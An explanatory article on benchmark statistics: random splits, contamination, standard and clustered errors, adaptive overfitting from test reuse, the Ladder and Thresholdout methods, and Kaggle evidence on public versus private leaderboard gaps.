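# How well a benchmark score predicts results on other splits and versions of the test

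## Test sets, splits and versions

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems, made up of a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for marking the answers. Developers run their models on it, publish the share of correct answers and compare the results. People mainly use the score to predict how a model will do on questions or tasks it hasn't been given yet, which may come from a held-back part of the benchmark, next year's edition, a harder test, or daily work in an office or laboratory. How far the prediction can be trusted depends mostly on how and why the new questions differ from the old ones.

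Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace modern benchmarking to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, was struggling to tell whether the AI projects it funded were making progress. DARPA gave every team the same concrete problem and data for building a system, then scored the systems on data the teams had not seen. Freiesleben and Zezulka identify four parts of this type of benchmark: a problem that defines what the system has to predict, a dataset with separate portions for training and evaluation, a performance measure, and a public leaderboard that ranks the models.

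### Training, validation and test data

Engineers traditionally divide their data into three sets. They train the model on the training set, using a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. They use the validation set to make choices about training, such as how large to make the model or when to stop. They use the test set for the final measurement. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, says that people can use the training set however they like and then rank models by their results on the test set.

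The validation set needs to be separate because choosing between models is a form of fitting. A developer who tries fifty variants of a model and keeps the one with the best validation score has selected partly for ability and partly for luck on those questions. The luck does not carry over to new questions, so the chosen model's validation score is somewhat too high. The same thing happens to a test set if developers repeatedly test on it and keep whatever raises the score. This is usually called adaptive overfitting, which means that gains come from repeated adjustment to one test set and vanish on a fresh draw of questions.

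The old arrangement is less clear for language models. They train on huge collections of text, much of it from the internet, and many of their benchmarks consist only of test questions. Evaluators must still choose, for example, how to word the instructions and how long to let a model reason. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), therefore advises evaluators to divide the questions themselves. Two to five questions go into an exploratory set for trying things out by hand, typically 70–80% into a tuning set for settling the instructions, and 20–30% into an evaluation set that nobody looks at until the final run. The guide gives these percentages as a rule of thumb but requires that the sets do not overlap. The evaluation set is a held-out split,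 meaning a part of a benchmark's questions that is kept out of training and development and used only for testing.

### Independent draws from one source

Suppose a publisher builds a benchmark of 2,000 multiple-choice questions on school science. It gathers ten years of national examination papers, picks questions from them at random and has two teachers check every answer. It then shuffles the questions, releases 1,000 of them and keeps back two sets of 500. Model A answers 800 of the released questions correctly and Model B answers 760, so A ranks first with 80% to B's 76%.

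Nobody can directly observe the share of correct answers a model would give across all the questions the recipe could produce. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed list of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those on the list. People often report benchmark accuracy when they mean generalized accuracy.

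Freiesleben and Zezulka set out three conditions for getting from one to the other:

- The questions are independent of the model, so that, for example, nobody has trained the model on them.
- The questions are independent draws from one and the same source.
- There are enough questions for the average to settle down.

The second condition is that the draws are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). They are like marbles drawn from the same urn, where the colour of one doesn't help predict the colour of the next.

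Test questions are often not independent. An exam paper may ask five questions about one diagram, and a model that misreads the diagram may get all five wrong, so the five give an evaluator less information than five unrelated questions would. If shuffling puts three of them in the public set and two in a hidden one, the hidden two are not entirely new to a model that trained on the public three. The remedy is to shuffle by diagram, keeping each diagram's questions together. The textbook section *3.4 Resampling* gives a commercial equivalent. When a company's records hold several rows per customer, all of one customer's rows go to the same side of the split.

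Most real benchmarks are not random samples from a master list of questions. Their creators write or collect questions that seem good to them. *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (2026) argues that because a benchmark's set of tasks is fixed, it is hard to draw conclusions from it about anything outside. A random split avoids this problem for the sets it produces. However the publisher chose the 2,000 science questions, chance alone decided which set each one ended up in. Such sets are called distributionally equivalent splits. An evaluator can treat them as random draws from the same source, and any difference in their difficulty is due to chance. Distribution shift, by contrast, is a systematic difference between the sources of two sets of questions, whether in topic, difficulty, wording, answer format or anything else that affects how often models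 succeed.

### Who gets to see the questions

Anyone can download a public test set, which makes it useful for research but also means that its questions will eventually turn up in training data. Benchmark makers therefore hold some questions back. They show a semi-private set only to outside model providers, during testing, and keep a private set from almost everyone.

Semi-private test sets exist because the most capable commercial models run on their owners' computers, so a tester has to send the questions there. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a series of reasoning benchmarks, makes providers agree not to retain this data, but it acknowledges that some could leak over time, which is why it calls the set "semi-private". A fully private set works for models that the tester can run offline, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* reserves its private set for self-contained competition entries. In July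 2026 the US government agency NIST (2026) launched a similar programme, in which developers volunteer their models for testing on blind data inside a closed environment.

All this guards against contamination, the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in a model's training data. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, use the word more broadly, for any route by which information about the answers reaches a model and lets it score without the ability being tested. They distinguish five routes. In direct contamination, the training data contain the question itself, perhaps paraphrased. In derivative contamination, they contain the document the question is based on. In temporal contamination, the question is about how something will turn out, and the training data already include the outcome. In distributional contamination, the question is new,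 but its pattern is so common in the training data that the model can skip the intended reasoning. The fifth route occurs during the test, when a model with web or file access finds the answer and copies it.

Angulo and colleagues mainly argue that hiding the questions closes only the first route. In the science benchmark, for example, the publisher can keep 1,000 questions private, but the textbooks that the examiners worked from are all over the internet.

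### Four kinds of second test

The publisher now runs Model A on the semi-private 500, a random split of the same pool. A result of 78% or 82% would be unremarkable, because chance error on a sample of 500 questions is about two percentage points. A result of 65% would be alarming. Random splitting rules out a systematic difference in difficulty, so the likely explanation would be something about the model's history with the public questions, such as contamination.

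**A new set made by the same procedure.** A year later, the publisher repeats the whole procedure with the latest examination papers and two new teachers. Although the source is nominally the same, the examiners may have changed the syllabus, and the new teachers may throw out ambiguous questions that the first two would have kept. If Model A scores 75% on the new set, the new questions may be harder, or part of the original 80% may have come from contamination or adaptive overfitting. The drop alone does not favour either explanation.

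A benchmark version is a release whose questions, answers, scoring or test conditions differ from those of an earlier release. Suppose editors discover that 50 of the 1,000 public questions have the wrong answer in the key. On 10 of the 50, Model A chose the wrong option that was marked correct. On 35 it gave the true answer and got no credit, and on the remaining 5 it was wrong under either key. With the same answers from A, its score becomes 790 out of 950, or 83.2%, if the editors delete all 50 questions, and 825 out of 1,000, or 82.5%, if they correct the key instead. Real revisions often also change the number of options or the tools a model may use. Under the International Network's guide, evaluators should number versions consistently, with a new major number for a significant change of design, a minor number for additions and adjustments, and a patch number for bug fixes, so that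 every score can be traced to the exact test that produced it.

**A deliberately harder or more specialised set.** An adversarial set consists of questions written or selected because particular models get them wrong. The simplest way to make one is to keep the 200 public questions that Model A failed. If both models repeat their answers, A scores 0% and Model B, which answered 60 of the 200 correctly, scores 30%. B moves into first place because of how the questions were selected, although it was the weaker model on the full set. The selection also concentrates errors in the answer key. Of the 50 faulty questions, 40 are among those A was marked wrong on, so faulty questions make up 20% of the adversarial set, compared with 5% of the original.

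A hard subset is a part of an existing benchmark that its makers keep because models or people find it difficult. The selection need not single out one model. Keeping the questions that most pupils failed, for example, would lower scores without obviously favouring A or B. A task-specific set takes its questions from one narrow job or use. Three hundred questions from the technicians of a water-treatment plant would still be science questions, but the answers might depend on dosing tables and local regulations that no school examination covers. No sampling argument connects the 80% to a score on that set, so any connection has to come from evidence that models which do well on one also do well on the other.

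### Three predictions from one score

A reader who sees "Model A, 80%" may be expecting any of three things, and they can fail separately.

One possible prediction from a benchmark score is that the model will get the same score on a second test set. This requires the second set to have the same expected difficulty as the first. A random split provides such a set, while a new set built by the same recipe only approximates it.

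Another prediction is that the models will keep the same order. This can hold even when the scores change: if the new examination papers lower both models' scores by five points, A still leads, by 75% to 71%. The order can also change when the scores are similar. Two models half a point apart may easily swap places on another random split while each stays within two points of its old score. The extreme case is saturation, when the best models' scores are so crowded near a benchmark's ceiling that it can no longer distinguish them. A saturated benchmark may predict the scores on another random split very accurately but the order hardly at all. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated only if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level that any model has been observed to reach. If only the first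 condition holds, the paper calls this stagnation. With 50 wrong answers in the key, a model that knew all of school science would score 95% on the public questions, so five models crowded at 94% would mean saturation, while five crowded at 40% would mean stagnation.

The remaining expectation is that the result will hold for another kind of task. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this external validity, and distinguish it from the internal validity that their three sampling conditions secure. A random split cannot test external validity, however many questions it has, because both parts contain the same kind of question. For example, if derivative contamination means that Model A has learned the textbooks behind the examinations, it scores higher on the public and hidden questions alike. Its 80% score is repeated on the hidden questions, but the publisher learns nothing about how A would handle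 material that is in no textbook.

Different readers depend on different predictions. A developer choosing between two candidate models mainly needs the order to be right. A buyer needs to know how well a system will do the buyer's own work, which is usually another kind of task. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* names business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the readers of evaluation reports. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), citing work by Burden and colleagues, notes that developers and regulators also use capability tests to judge whether a model is safe to release. They need to predict what the model could do outside the test, because a model that ranks below its rivals is still unsafe if all of them can do the dangerous thing. In Europe they are under some formal pressure to justify that prediction. According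 to the International Network's guide, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity as well as internal validity and reproducibility.

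## What a random split guarantees, and what other test sets cannot

Suppose the publisher of the school-science benchmark randomly splits all 2,000 questions into two sets of 1,000. Because chance alone decides where each question goes, a model's expected score is the same on both sets. Medical researchers rely on the same argument when they toss a coin to decide which patients get a drug and which get a placebo. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that nothing but chance influences a coin toss, so no hidden factor can make healthier patients more likely to end up in one group.

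A random split's guarantee holds however odd the pool of data is. The textbook's history of MNIST, a widely used set of handwritten digits, gives an example. The original training digits came from US Census Bureau employees and the test digits from high-school students, so the two sets differed systematically. MNIST's creators mixed the two sources before dividing them into new training and test sets.

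When an adversarial pool of questions is split at random, a model's score on one half still predicts its score on the other. Suppose writers produce 2,000 questions designed to make Model A fail, and A scores 10% on a random half. The best prediction for the other half is also 10%, give or take about 2.6 points. That score doesn't predict how A will do on ordinary school-science questions, which come from a different source. The random split also has to come after any selection of questions. If the publisher splits the pool first and then removes the questions A failed from one half, A's score on that half no longer predicts its score on the other.

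### How large the chance difference is

Hoeffding's bound limits the chance error for any model and any level of accuracy. Let p be a model's true accuracy, the share of questions it would get right across the whole source, and let n be the number of independently drawn test questions. The probability that the observed score misses p by more than ε is at most

2 · exp(−2nε²).

The derivation in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) fixes one model before the questions are drawn. The model's results on separate questions are then independent of each other, and the bound follows. For 1,000 questions, the bound is 5% at ε = 0.043, so the score is within 4.3 points of the true accuracy with at least 95% probability.

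The standard error usually gives a narrower interval. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting it beside every benchmark score. For right-or-wrong questions it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is estimated by the observed score and n is the number of questions. At 80% on 1,000 questions, this is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000) = 0.0126, or 1.26 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, about 2.5 points, so Model A's true accuracy plausibly lies between 77.5% and 82.5%. This interval is narrower than Hoeffding's because it uses the observed 80% and assumes that the average of many independent answers approximately follows a bell curve.

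The margin for predicting A's score on the other half is wider, because that score also has chance error. Variances (squared standard errors) add, so the standard error of the difference between the two scores is √2 × 1.26, or 1.79 points, and the 95% margin is about 3.5 points. A score of 80% on one half predicts a score between 76.5% and 83.5% on the other.

The margin is the same 3.5 points if we treat the 2,000 questions as the whole population and only the shuffle as random. Each half contains half the pool, which reduces the variance of its score to p(1 − p)/2n. But the two halves deviate from the pool's score by equal amounts in opposite directions, because any question in one half is missing from the other. The difference between them is therefore twice the deviation of either one and has four times the variance, 2p(1 − p)/n, the same as for two independent draws. So predicting one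 half's score from the other's requires no assumption about how the pool relates to anything outside it.

Two models that answer the same questions can be compared more precisely than their separate margins of error suggest. In the example, A correctly answered 100 questions that B missed, B correctly answered 60 that A missed, and they tied on the other 840. Miller advises computing the standard error from these question-by-question differences. Here that gives 1.26 points, compared with 1.85 if the pairing is ignored. A's lead of 4 points has a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 6.5. B could lead on another random 1,000 questions, but this is unlikely, because A's lead would have to fall by more than 4 points and the standard error of the change between the two sets is about 1.8.

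In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) took 8,400 hidden test examples from a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, and split them in half at random 20 times. The scores of the top 50 entries changed noticeably from one split to the next, but they mostly rose or fell together because the entries used related methods and failed on roughly the same examples. Such shared movement tends to preserve the ranking while the scores change. The order at the very top was still uncertain, because only two of the next nine entries differed significantly from the leader after a correction for multiple comparisons.

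Part of the chance error comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently on another attempt, and the rest comes from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers per question reduces only the first part. In Miller's worked example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, averaging four answers per question halves the variance of the score, and averaging more can remove at most two-thirds of it.

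The bell-curve approximation is unreliable on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 tests of between 3 and 100 questions, with known true accuracies. At 100 questions, the approximation's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets all 20 questions right on a 20-question test, its standard error is zero, which would mean there is no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend using either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which in this case runs from 84% to 100%.

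### Questions that come in groups

These calculations count every question as a separate piece of evidence. Twenty coding tasks from one code repository, the shared store that holds a software project, are related in the same way as exam questions about one diagram. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this. It starts with the ordinary variance and adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

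SE² = (ordinary SE)² + (1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two questions from one group, s̄ is the overall average, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If the results within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains. If a model always passes or fails a group as a whole, each group counts as a single question.

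If each group has m tasks and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the formula is equivalent to multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 1,000 tasks, 20 from each of 50 repositories, a modest correlation of 0.2 multiplies the variance by 4.8 and widens the margin around a score of 80% from 2.5 points to 5.4. The 1,000 tasks then carry about as much information as 208 unrelated ones.

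Miller computed both kinds of standard error on real benchmarks with Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Its clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula, so by that measure the 9,622 questions give only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The clustered error was 1.88 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, and 1.10 times on RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage.

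When questions come in groups, what a split can predict depends on whether the publisher shuffles individual questions or whole groups. Suppose a pool holds 2,000 tasks from 100 repositories. If the publisher shuffles individual tasks, most repositories end up in both halves, and the halves will agree within the usual 3.5 points. But that agreement gives little idea of how the model would do on projects in neither half. If the publisher shuffles whole repositories instead, the margin between the halves widens to about 7.7 points at the same correlation of 0.2, and it now describes what to expect from unfamiliar projects of the same kind.

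The Python library *evalci* (2026) builds its intervals by redrawing whole groups. It treats several answers to one question as a group, since counting them as independent would understate the error. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) connects Miller's formula to mixed-effects models, which describe the shared part of each group's results. Such a model uses one figure for how strongly questions cluster. That figure is only an average when some passages have nearly identical questions and others don't. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors also give unreliable intervals when the test is small.

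### What a hard set leaves open

Suppose that 5% of the questions the examiners write require several steps of calculation, and that Model A answers 20% of this hard type correctly. Its overall accuracy is

0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × x,

where x is its accuracy on everything else. If x is zero, the total is 1%. If x is 100%, the total is 96%. The hard-type score can be exact, from a million questions, and the overall score could still lie anywhere in that range. More hard questions would only measure the 20% more precisely.

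Predicting the score on hard questions from the overall score is just as uncertain. Hard questions make up about 5% of the test, so an overall score of 80% is compatible with any score on them from 0% to 100%, while the score on the remaining questions varies only from 84% to 79%. A random sample of 1,000 questions would contain about 50 hard ones. If the publisher labels them, readers can estimate the hard-question score directly, but a result of 20% on those 50 has a standard error of nearly 6 points.

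Rankings can also reverse. Suppose A scores 20% on the hard type and 83% on the rest, while B scores 40% and 78%. A leads overall, 80% to 76%, but B leads by 20 points on a test made only of hard questions. Each ranking is correct for its own mix of questions.

A score on the hard questions becomes useful for predicting the overall score once the publisher also has a random sample of the other questions and knows the proportion of each type. The publisher can then predict the score for a different mix too. If half of next year's questions were hard, A would fall to about 51% and B to 59%, provided that each model's accuracy within each type stayed the same. This assumption often fails, because new hard questions may be hard for a different reason.

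Without further evidence, a score on a hard or task-specific test set supports predictions only about more questions from the same source, and only if the set is a fair sample of that source. If the makers chose the questions because a particular model failed them, the selection also distorts that model's score.

### What a sample without failures can rule out

A random sample can miss rare failures. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes all n questions in a random safety test is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A model with a higher failure rate would have more than a 95% chance of failing at least one question, so a tester who sees no failures can reasonably rule out rates above 3/n, but not rates below it.

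For a model that answers 1,000 random questions without a failure, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.3%. If the public then asks the model a million questions of the same kind, 3,000 failures would be consistent with the perfect test result. Lowering the limit to one failure in 100,000 would take about 300,000 random questions with no failures. The ordinary standard error doesn't reflect this uncertainty, because it is zero when there are no failures. The Wilson interval for the failure rate on 1,000 questions runs from 0% to 0.38%, slightly more cautious than the 3/n rule because it is two-sided.

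A fault that affects one question in 10,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing in a 1,000-question test. The failure rate also doesn't measure how severe failures are, and a rare failure may matter most.

The 3/n limit doesn't apply to people who search for failures on purpose, because their questions come from a different source than ordinary use. Suppose a peculiar phrase always makes a model give dangerous instructions, but no ordinary user ever types it. The model's failure rate on a random sample of ordinary use would be zero, however large the sample, but an attacker who discovered the phrase would succeed every time.

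One confirmed failure from an adversarial search proves that the model can fail in that way, a possibility that a random sample with no failures cannot rule out. However, the search does not measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. A team that reports 900 successful attacks out of 1,000 attempts has shown that the model is vulnerable to that team's methods, but ordinary users might see a failure once a year or many times a day.

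### Dividing a change in score into three gaps

A model's score often drops when its testers move to a newly built set, and the publisher wants to know why. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, divide the change into three parts. They work with error rates, the share of wrong answers. Let L(S) be a model's error on the old test set and L(D) its error across the whole source of that set. Let L(S′) and L(D′) be the same quantities for the new set. Then

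L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)].

The equation is true by arithmetic, since L(D) and L(D′) cancel out.

- **Adaptivity gap, L(S) − L(D).** The difference between a model's error on the old questions and on their source. If developers have tuned the model to those questions or trained on them, this gap goes beyond ordinary chance error.
- **Distribution gap, L(D) − L(D′).** The systematic difference between the old source and the new one. Larger test sets measure it better but don't shrink it.
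- **Sampling gap, L(D′) − L(S′).** The chance error from using a limited number of new questions. Recht and colleagues call this the generalization gap.

With 10,000 new images, Recht and colleagues could keep the sampling gap within about one percentage point at 95% confidence and within two at 99.99%. The other two gaps are harder to tell apart, because either could cause a drop in a single model's score.

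A hidden random split separates the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap. Suppose Model A scores 80% on the 1,000 public science questions, 74% on a hidden split of 500, and 68% on 1,000 questions from the following year. The public and hidden questions come from the same source, so the 6-point drop between them estimates the adaptivity gap. The further 6-point drop from the hidden split to the new questions estimates the distribution gap. Each estimate is uncertain by nearly 5 points.

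In the ideal check described by Recht and colleagues, a benchmark's original makers would have collected a larger pool, split it at random into two test sets and hidden one for several years. Recht and colleagues knew of no such hidden set for the two image benchmarks they studied, so they compared many models from a decade of research. Later models followed more rounds of tuning on the same test, so if tuning explained the drops in score, later models should show larger drops.

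Derivative contamination, such as training on the textbooks the examinations are based on, does not show up in the adaptivity gap because it lowers both L(S) and L(D). It shows up only in the distribution gap, when the model is tested on questions written from other material.

### How feedback from a test breaks independence

Hoeffding's bound and the standard error both assume that the model is independent of the questions, a condition that Freiesleben and Zezulka also list. If a developer prepares k models before seeing any scores, the assumption still holds for each model, but the chance that at least one score is far off grows with k. Blum and Hardt add up the k separate probabilities to show that the chance of at least one score being off by more than ε is at most 2k · exp(−2nε²). On 1,000 questions, the 95% margin rises from 4.3 points for one model to 6.4 for 100 models and 8.0 for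 10,000. In general, the error is of order √((log k)/n), so it grows slowly with the number of models.

Feedback changes this. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, point out that once an analyst uses earlier results to choose the next step, that step depends on the data, and the data no longer act as a fresh sample for it. A simple attack, which appears both in Blum and Hardt's paper and in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, shows how bad the outcome can be. Take a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are coin flips, so that nobody can truly do better than 50%. The attacker proceeds as follows:

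1. Submit k lists of random answers and note their scores.
2. Throw away every list that scored below 50%.
3. Answer each question by a majority vote of the remaining lists.

Each surviving list scored above 50% by luck, with an average margin of about 1.3 points, and the vote combines these small advantages. The combined list scores about 64% with 400 submissions and about 71% with 1,000. Keeping only the best random list would give about 55% in both cases. The attacker's true accuracy is still 50%, and the score would return to that level on fresh questions.

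The error from this attack is of order √(k/n), so once the number of submissions approaches the number of questions, the test guarantees almost nothing in the worst case. No other strategy can produce a much larger error. A test of n questions has n + 1 possible scores, so a developer with a fixed strategy can follow at most (n + 1)ᵏ paths through k rounds of feedback. In principle, someone could list every model on every path before drawing the test questions. The bound for models fixed in advance therefore applies to this list, with k · log(n + 1) in place of log k, and the error is at most of order √(k · log(n + 1)/n).

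Ordinary developers don't submit random guesses. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) found that tuning on the test set raised scores only slightly and barely changed rankings. Theorists have several explanations for why the worst case is so pessimistic. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, competing models tend to get the same questions right, so the paths through the tree lead to far fewer distinct sets of answers than the count allows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) develops a related idea for AI research agents, which is that if a short description is enough to specify an agent's model, there were few models the agent could have chosen.

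Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that the number of submissions an attacker needs for a given false gain grows at least in proportion to the number of answer categories. Their strongest attack on ImageNet, a benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 categories, gained about 3 points after 5,000 submissions.

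### The Ladder

A competition organiser can limit the damage by publishing less. Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, works on error rates, where lower is better:

1. The organiser chooses a step size η, such as one percentage point, and keeps a record of the lowest error so far.
2. For each submission, the organiser computes the error on the hidden questions.
3. If the error is below the record by more than η, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, and it becomes the new record.
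4. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old record and reveals nothing more about the submission.

Each new record lowers the published error by at least η, and the error cannot go below zero. With a step of one point, there can be only about 100 new records, even after a million submissions. A short list of which submissions set records and what they scored is enough to reconstruct all the feedback, so there are far fewer possible feedback histories than (n + 1)ᵏ. Blum and Hardt apply Hoeffding's bound to this smaller set and obtain an error of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which grows very slowly with the number of submissions.

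The guarantee covers only the best result so far, and a developer whose model falls just short of the record never learns its score. The proof is also loose for small tests. For 1,000 submissions to a 1,000-question benchmark, the inequality allows an error of more than 30 points, even with a well-chosen step. The proof does establish how the error grows with k.

Blum and Hardt therefore tested a practical version that automatically sets the step to one standard error of the question-by-question difference between the new submission and the record holder. For a comparison like the one between A and B, that would be about 1.3 points. They ran the majority-vote attack against a leaderboard based on 4,000 hidden answers. The usual Kaggle leaderboard became badly wrong as submissions accumulated, while the Ladder's error stayed about as small as chance would produce among that many random guesses.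 On 1,785 real submissions to the photo-quality contest, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's system.

Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, later added random noise to both the comparison and the published result. With this change, the error shrinks with test size n as n^(−0.4) instead of n^(−1/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error for 1,000 questions falls from 0.10 to 0.06, compared with about 0.03 for models fixed in advance.

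### The reusable holdout

The Ladder reports a score only when a model sets a new record. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues present Thresholdout, a method for analysts who want to check every model. The analyst has unrestricted access to a training set but can reach the held-out set only through the algorithm, which is limited to a fixed number of corrections.

1. The analyst submits a model or any other quantity to check.
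2. The algorithm computes its average on the training set and on the held-out set.
3. It compares the difference with a threshold, such as 0.04, plus a little random noise.
4. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the training-set average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
5. If the difference is larger, it returns the held-out average with random noise added, draws fresh noise for the threshold and subtracts one from the budget.
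6. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about people without exposing any individual. It ensures that replacing one question in the held-out set would hardly change the probability of any given result of a check. An analyst who cannot detect the effect of single questions cannot fit a model to the peculiarities of those questions. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of corrections stays below roughly the square of that size.

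They demonstrated Thresholdout on pure noise. They used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label that was effectively a coin flip. The simulated analyst chose the 500 attributes that seemed most related to the label, checked them against the held-out set and combined them into a model. The model's accuracy on the reused held-out set was over 63%, although its true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout removed this false gain, apart from errors of up to the 0.04 threshold. When they made 20 attributes informative, the analyst could still find a good model using Thresholdout.

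The theorem allows any dataset to serve as the training set, so a benchmark publisher could use the public questions. The publisher would either tell developers that a model's public score holds up on the private questions or give them a noisy version of the private score.

### Leaderboards with more than one winner

The Ladder depends on new records being rare. Many benchmarks for language models now report separate scores for several tasks, and users may weigh these differently. A model can then become the best under some weighting without improving the overall average, so there are many more records to announce. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) studied how many test questions it takes to track the best score reliably under every weighting. With any fixed number of criteria, such as tasks, the number of questions needed grows only as log k,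 as it does without feedback. Once the number of criteria reaches a multiple of log k, the number of questions needed grows as √k, even if the publisher uses the best possible method of releasing results.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked data from four real benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. Their submissions were routers, small programs that send each question to one of two language models. They combined random routers by majority vote. In one version, the attacker saw an average score only when it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task. The table averages the results over the four benchmarks.

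| Feedback to the attacker | Largest gap between reused and held-out results (90th percentile) | Trials with a false winner |
|---|---|---|
| New records in the average score | 4.1 points | 48.5% |
| Task scores of unbeaten submissions | 8.4 points | 95.2% |

A false winner ranked first on the reused questions but not on a held-out split. The attacks used thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Still, the attacks weaken Blum and Hardt's suggestion that benchmarks remain reliable despite reuse because researchers respond mainly to clear improvements on the previous best.

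AI agents that improve themselves could make thousands of submissions without intending to cheat. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes giving such an agent only a yes or no after each change. After k changes, there are at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers. The method divides a fixed allowance for error among these sequences, which limits the risk of accepting a false improvement over the whole run.

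## Competitions and rebuilt image test sets

Kaggle's competitions provide the cleanest test of whether developers overfit to a test set they use repeatedly. A competition's organiser supplies a training set with answers and a test set without them. Kaggle randomly splits the test set into a public and a private part. Contestants cannot see which part an example belongs to, so they submit predictions for every example. Until the deadline, the leaderboard shows only scores on the public part. Kaggle then releases the private scores, which decide the winner. Because the split is random, a gap between the two scores points to chance or adaptive overfitting.

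Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 of the 1,461 competitions Kaggle hosted at the time. They included only classification competitions that had at least 1,000 submissions before the deadline and were scored by a measure used in at least ten competitions. They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy because Kaggle publishes only total scores, which are enough to calculate the chance error for accuracy but not for the other measures.

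For each competition, they plotted every submission's private accuracy against its public accuracy. If overfitting were widespread, public accuracy would keep rising while private accuracy stalled. In 33 of the 34 competitions, the fitted line lay close to the diagonal, where the two are equal. The busiest competition, on predicting voting outcomes, drew 35,247 submissions and had 249,344 public examples. With that many submissions, the majority-vote attack could raise a random guesser's accuracy to about 58% on yes-or-no questions. The real submissions stayed on the diagonal, even among the top 10%.

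In two other busy competitions, the top submissions' public and private scores did differ, by about one point. The public scores were higher in a contest to predict insurance purchases, as overfitting would cause. In a speech-recognition contest, the private scores were higher, which overfitting cannot explain.

### The exceptions on Kaggle

In the typical competition, the average public score across all submissions was within two points of the average private score, and it was higher about as often as it was lower. Five competitions had larger gaps, and in all five the public score was too high. In the competition with the largest gap, which was on detecting surfaces with a robot, the organisers confirmed that the public and private parts were not independent draws from the same source. Another had about 4,000 test examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people, so they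 provided far less evidence than 4,000 independent examples would. Of the other three, one had a public set of 90 examples, and two had private sets of 209 and 100. Averaging over thousands of submissions does not remove the chance error in such small sets, because the scores of similar models rise and fall together.

Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against adaptive overfitting. They also conclude that a faulty split may be a more pressing problem than reusing the test set.

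Their most sensitive analysis did find irregularities. They took the number of mistakes a submission made on the whole test set and calculated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as the real one. In most of the competitions they examined in detail, large gaps were more common than chance would predict. These gaps were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, as overfitting would produce.

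This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the calculation treats every submission as if it had its own random split, when thousands of similar models shared one. Large test sets also make small gaps statistically significant. The insurance contest had 59,657 public and 139,199 private examples, and at its typical accuracy of 55% the standard error of the gap is only 0.24 points. A one-point gap is about four standard errors, although it would hardly matter to anyone using the model. There was probably some overfitting, but only of about a point.

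Roelofs and colleagues deliberately left changes in rank out of their analysis. When many contestants are nearly tied, chance alone can move them many places, so a reshuffled leaderboard is poor evidence of overfitting. Their results support the prediction that a score will repeat on a random split, but they don't show how well the ranking of contestants with close scores repeats.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

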